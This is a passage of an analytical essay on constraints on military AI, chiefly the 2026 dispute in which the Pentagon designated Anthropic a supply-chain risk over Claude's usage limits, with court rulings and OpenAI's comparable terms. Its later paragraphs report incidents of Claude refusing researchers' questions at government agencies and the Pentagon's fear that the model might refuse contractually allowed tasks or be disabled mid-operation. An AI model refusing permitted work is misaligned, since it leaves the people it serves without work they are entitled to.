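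Verification could help states caught in the trap. Suppose both states agree to keep the constraint, and inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a cheat before it gains anything. If they catch one, the other state also drops the constraint, and both get −3. The expected value of cheating is then 2 × (1 − *q*) − 3 × *q*, or 2 − 5*q*. This is negative once *q* is above 0.4, so inspectors can miss more than half of all cheating and still leave the cheater worse off on average. They can't do much about mistrust, however, because a state that is already sure the other is cheating still does better by dropping the constraint.

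For software, even 40 per cent may be hard to reach. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether a Patriot crew has switched to auto-fire mode. Inspectors could more easily check things that take longer to change, such as how many such weapons a state deploys, where it puts them, and whether it can produce test records and tamper-proof logs. States would resist handing over the logs, because a rival could also use them to learn how well the weapons work.

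### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The largest recent dispute over a constraint concerned the fourth kind, a supplier's terms. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used a government version of Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025. The terms allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

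That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In his January strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Lin observed that the first threat implies Anthropic is a danger to national security, while the second implies it is essential.

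Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

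Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake would be. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

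**The Pentagon's reasons.** Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael worried that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He said Anthropic had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to phone the company for permission to make an exception to a limit. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes the argument more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

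According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in either of the things Anthropic refused: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". On that account, the two limits didn't stop the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do at the time. They might have done so later, since the Pentagon may need completely autonomous systems, according to its targeting doctrine of April 2026. The dispute was mainly about who should decide whether to use such systems if the need arose.

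#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how judges reached opposite results on the same facts.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
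| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Standing in early December 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In effect, with a request for rehearing apparently undecided |

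Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and had denied Anthropic a fair process. She also rejected the fear of sabotage. Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude, and can't alter a model or shut it down once the military has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose whatever supplier it likes, but she objected to the government punishing Anthropic.

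The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military AI during a war. In its September ruling, the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns the company's actions rather than its motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*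 (2026) reports her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Lin's findings largely rule out the possibility that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. They leave open the possibility that Claude might refuse on its own, because even a model that never changes can refuse a request that nobody tried in testing.

The evidence that this had happened is thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two incidents that the appeals court relied on. In the first, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin's order identifies a similar episode at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version. In the second, Anthropic had reportedly said that a military operation would break its terms. Lin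 found only that an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that Amodei had then told the Pentagon he had no objection. Other companies' models can refuse too, so changing suppliers may reduce the problem but doesn't remove it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed three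 major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

#### What the Pentagon gained and lost

The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September. In November Michael said on CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ban he described is much broader than the two uses in the court record, and hard to reconcile with Claude's work alongside Maven.

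Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding flaws in software. The Pentagon could answer that a refusal could get people killed during an operation but not during a software check. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, describes some disagreement within the administration about the company.

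The Pentagon gave up a product that Hegseth had called exquisite, and took on the work of replacing it, to escape limits on two things it said it didn't want to do. That looks like a poor trade if one counts only the first year. It looks better if the aim was to show other suppliers that insisting on such limits has consequences. Lin concluded that the motive was to make a public example, but the appeals court's majority disagreed. Some companies may also respond by deciding that military work isn't worth the risk, and that loss is hard to measure.

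The Pentagon has not fully escaped such terms either. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. On 8 July, the day the 180 days ran out, OpenAI published principles stating that its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports these limits but not the contracts' full wording, which determines how much OpenAI won. If the contracts forbid these uses outright, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it punished Anthropic for. If they forbid only what law and policy already forbid, OpenAI agreed to what Anthropic had refused. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he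 runs a competitor.

The Pentagon's best argument is that a company is an odd body to set limits on war. Nobody elected Amodei, and he or his successor could drop the limits as freely as he set them. But the strategy that removes suppliers' terms also lets officials waive policies and principles, which leaves the law as the main constraint, and no American statute yet specifies when a weapon may choose its own targets. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. A statute containing Anthropic's two limits would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, and the Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive it.
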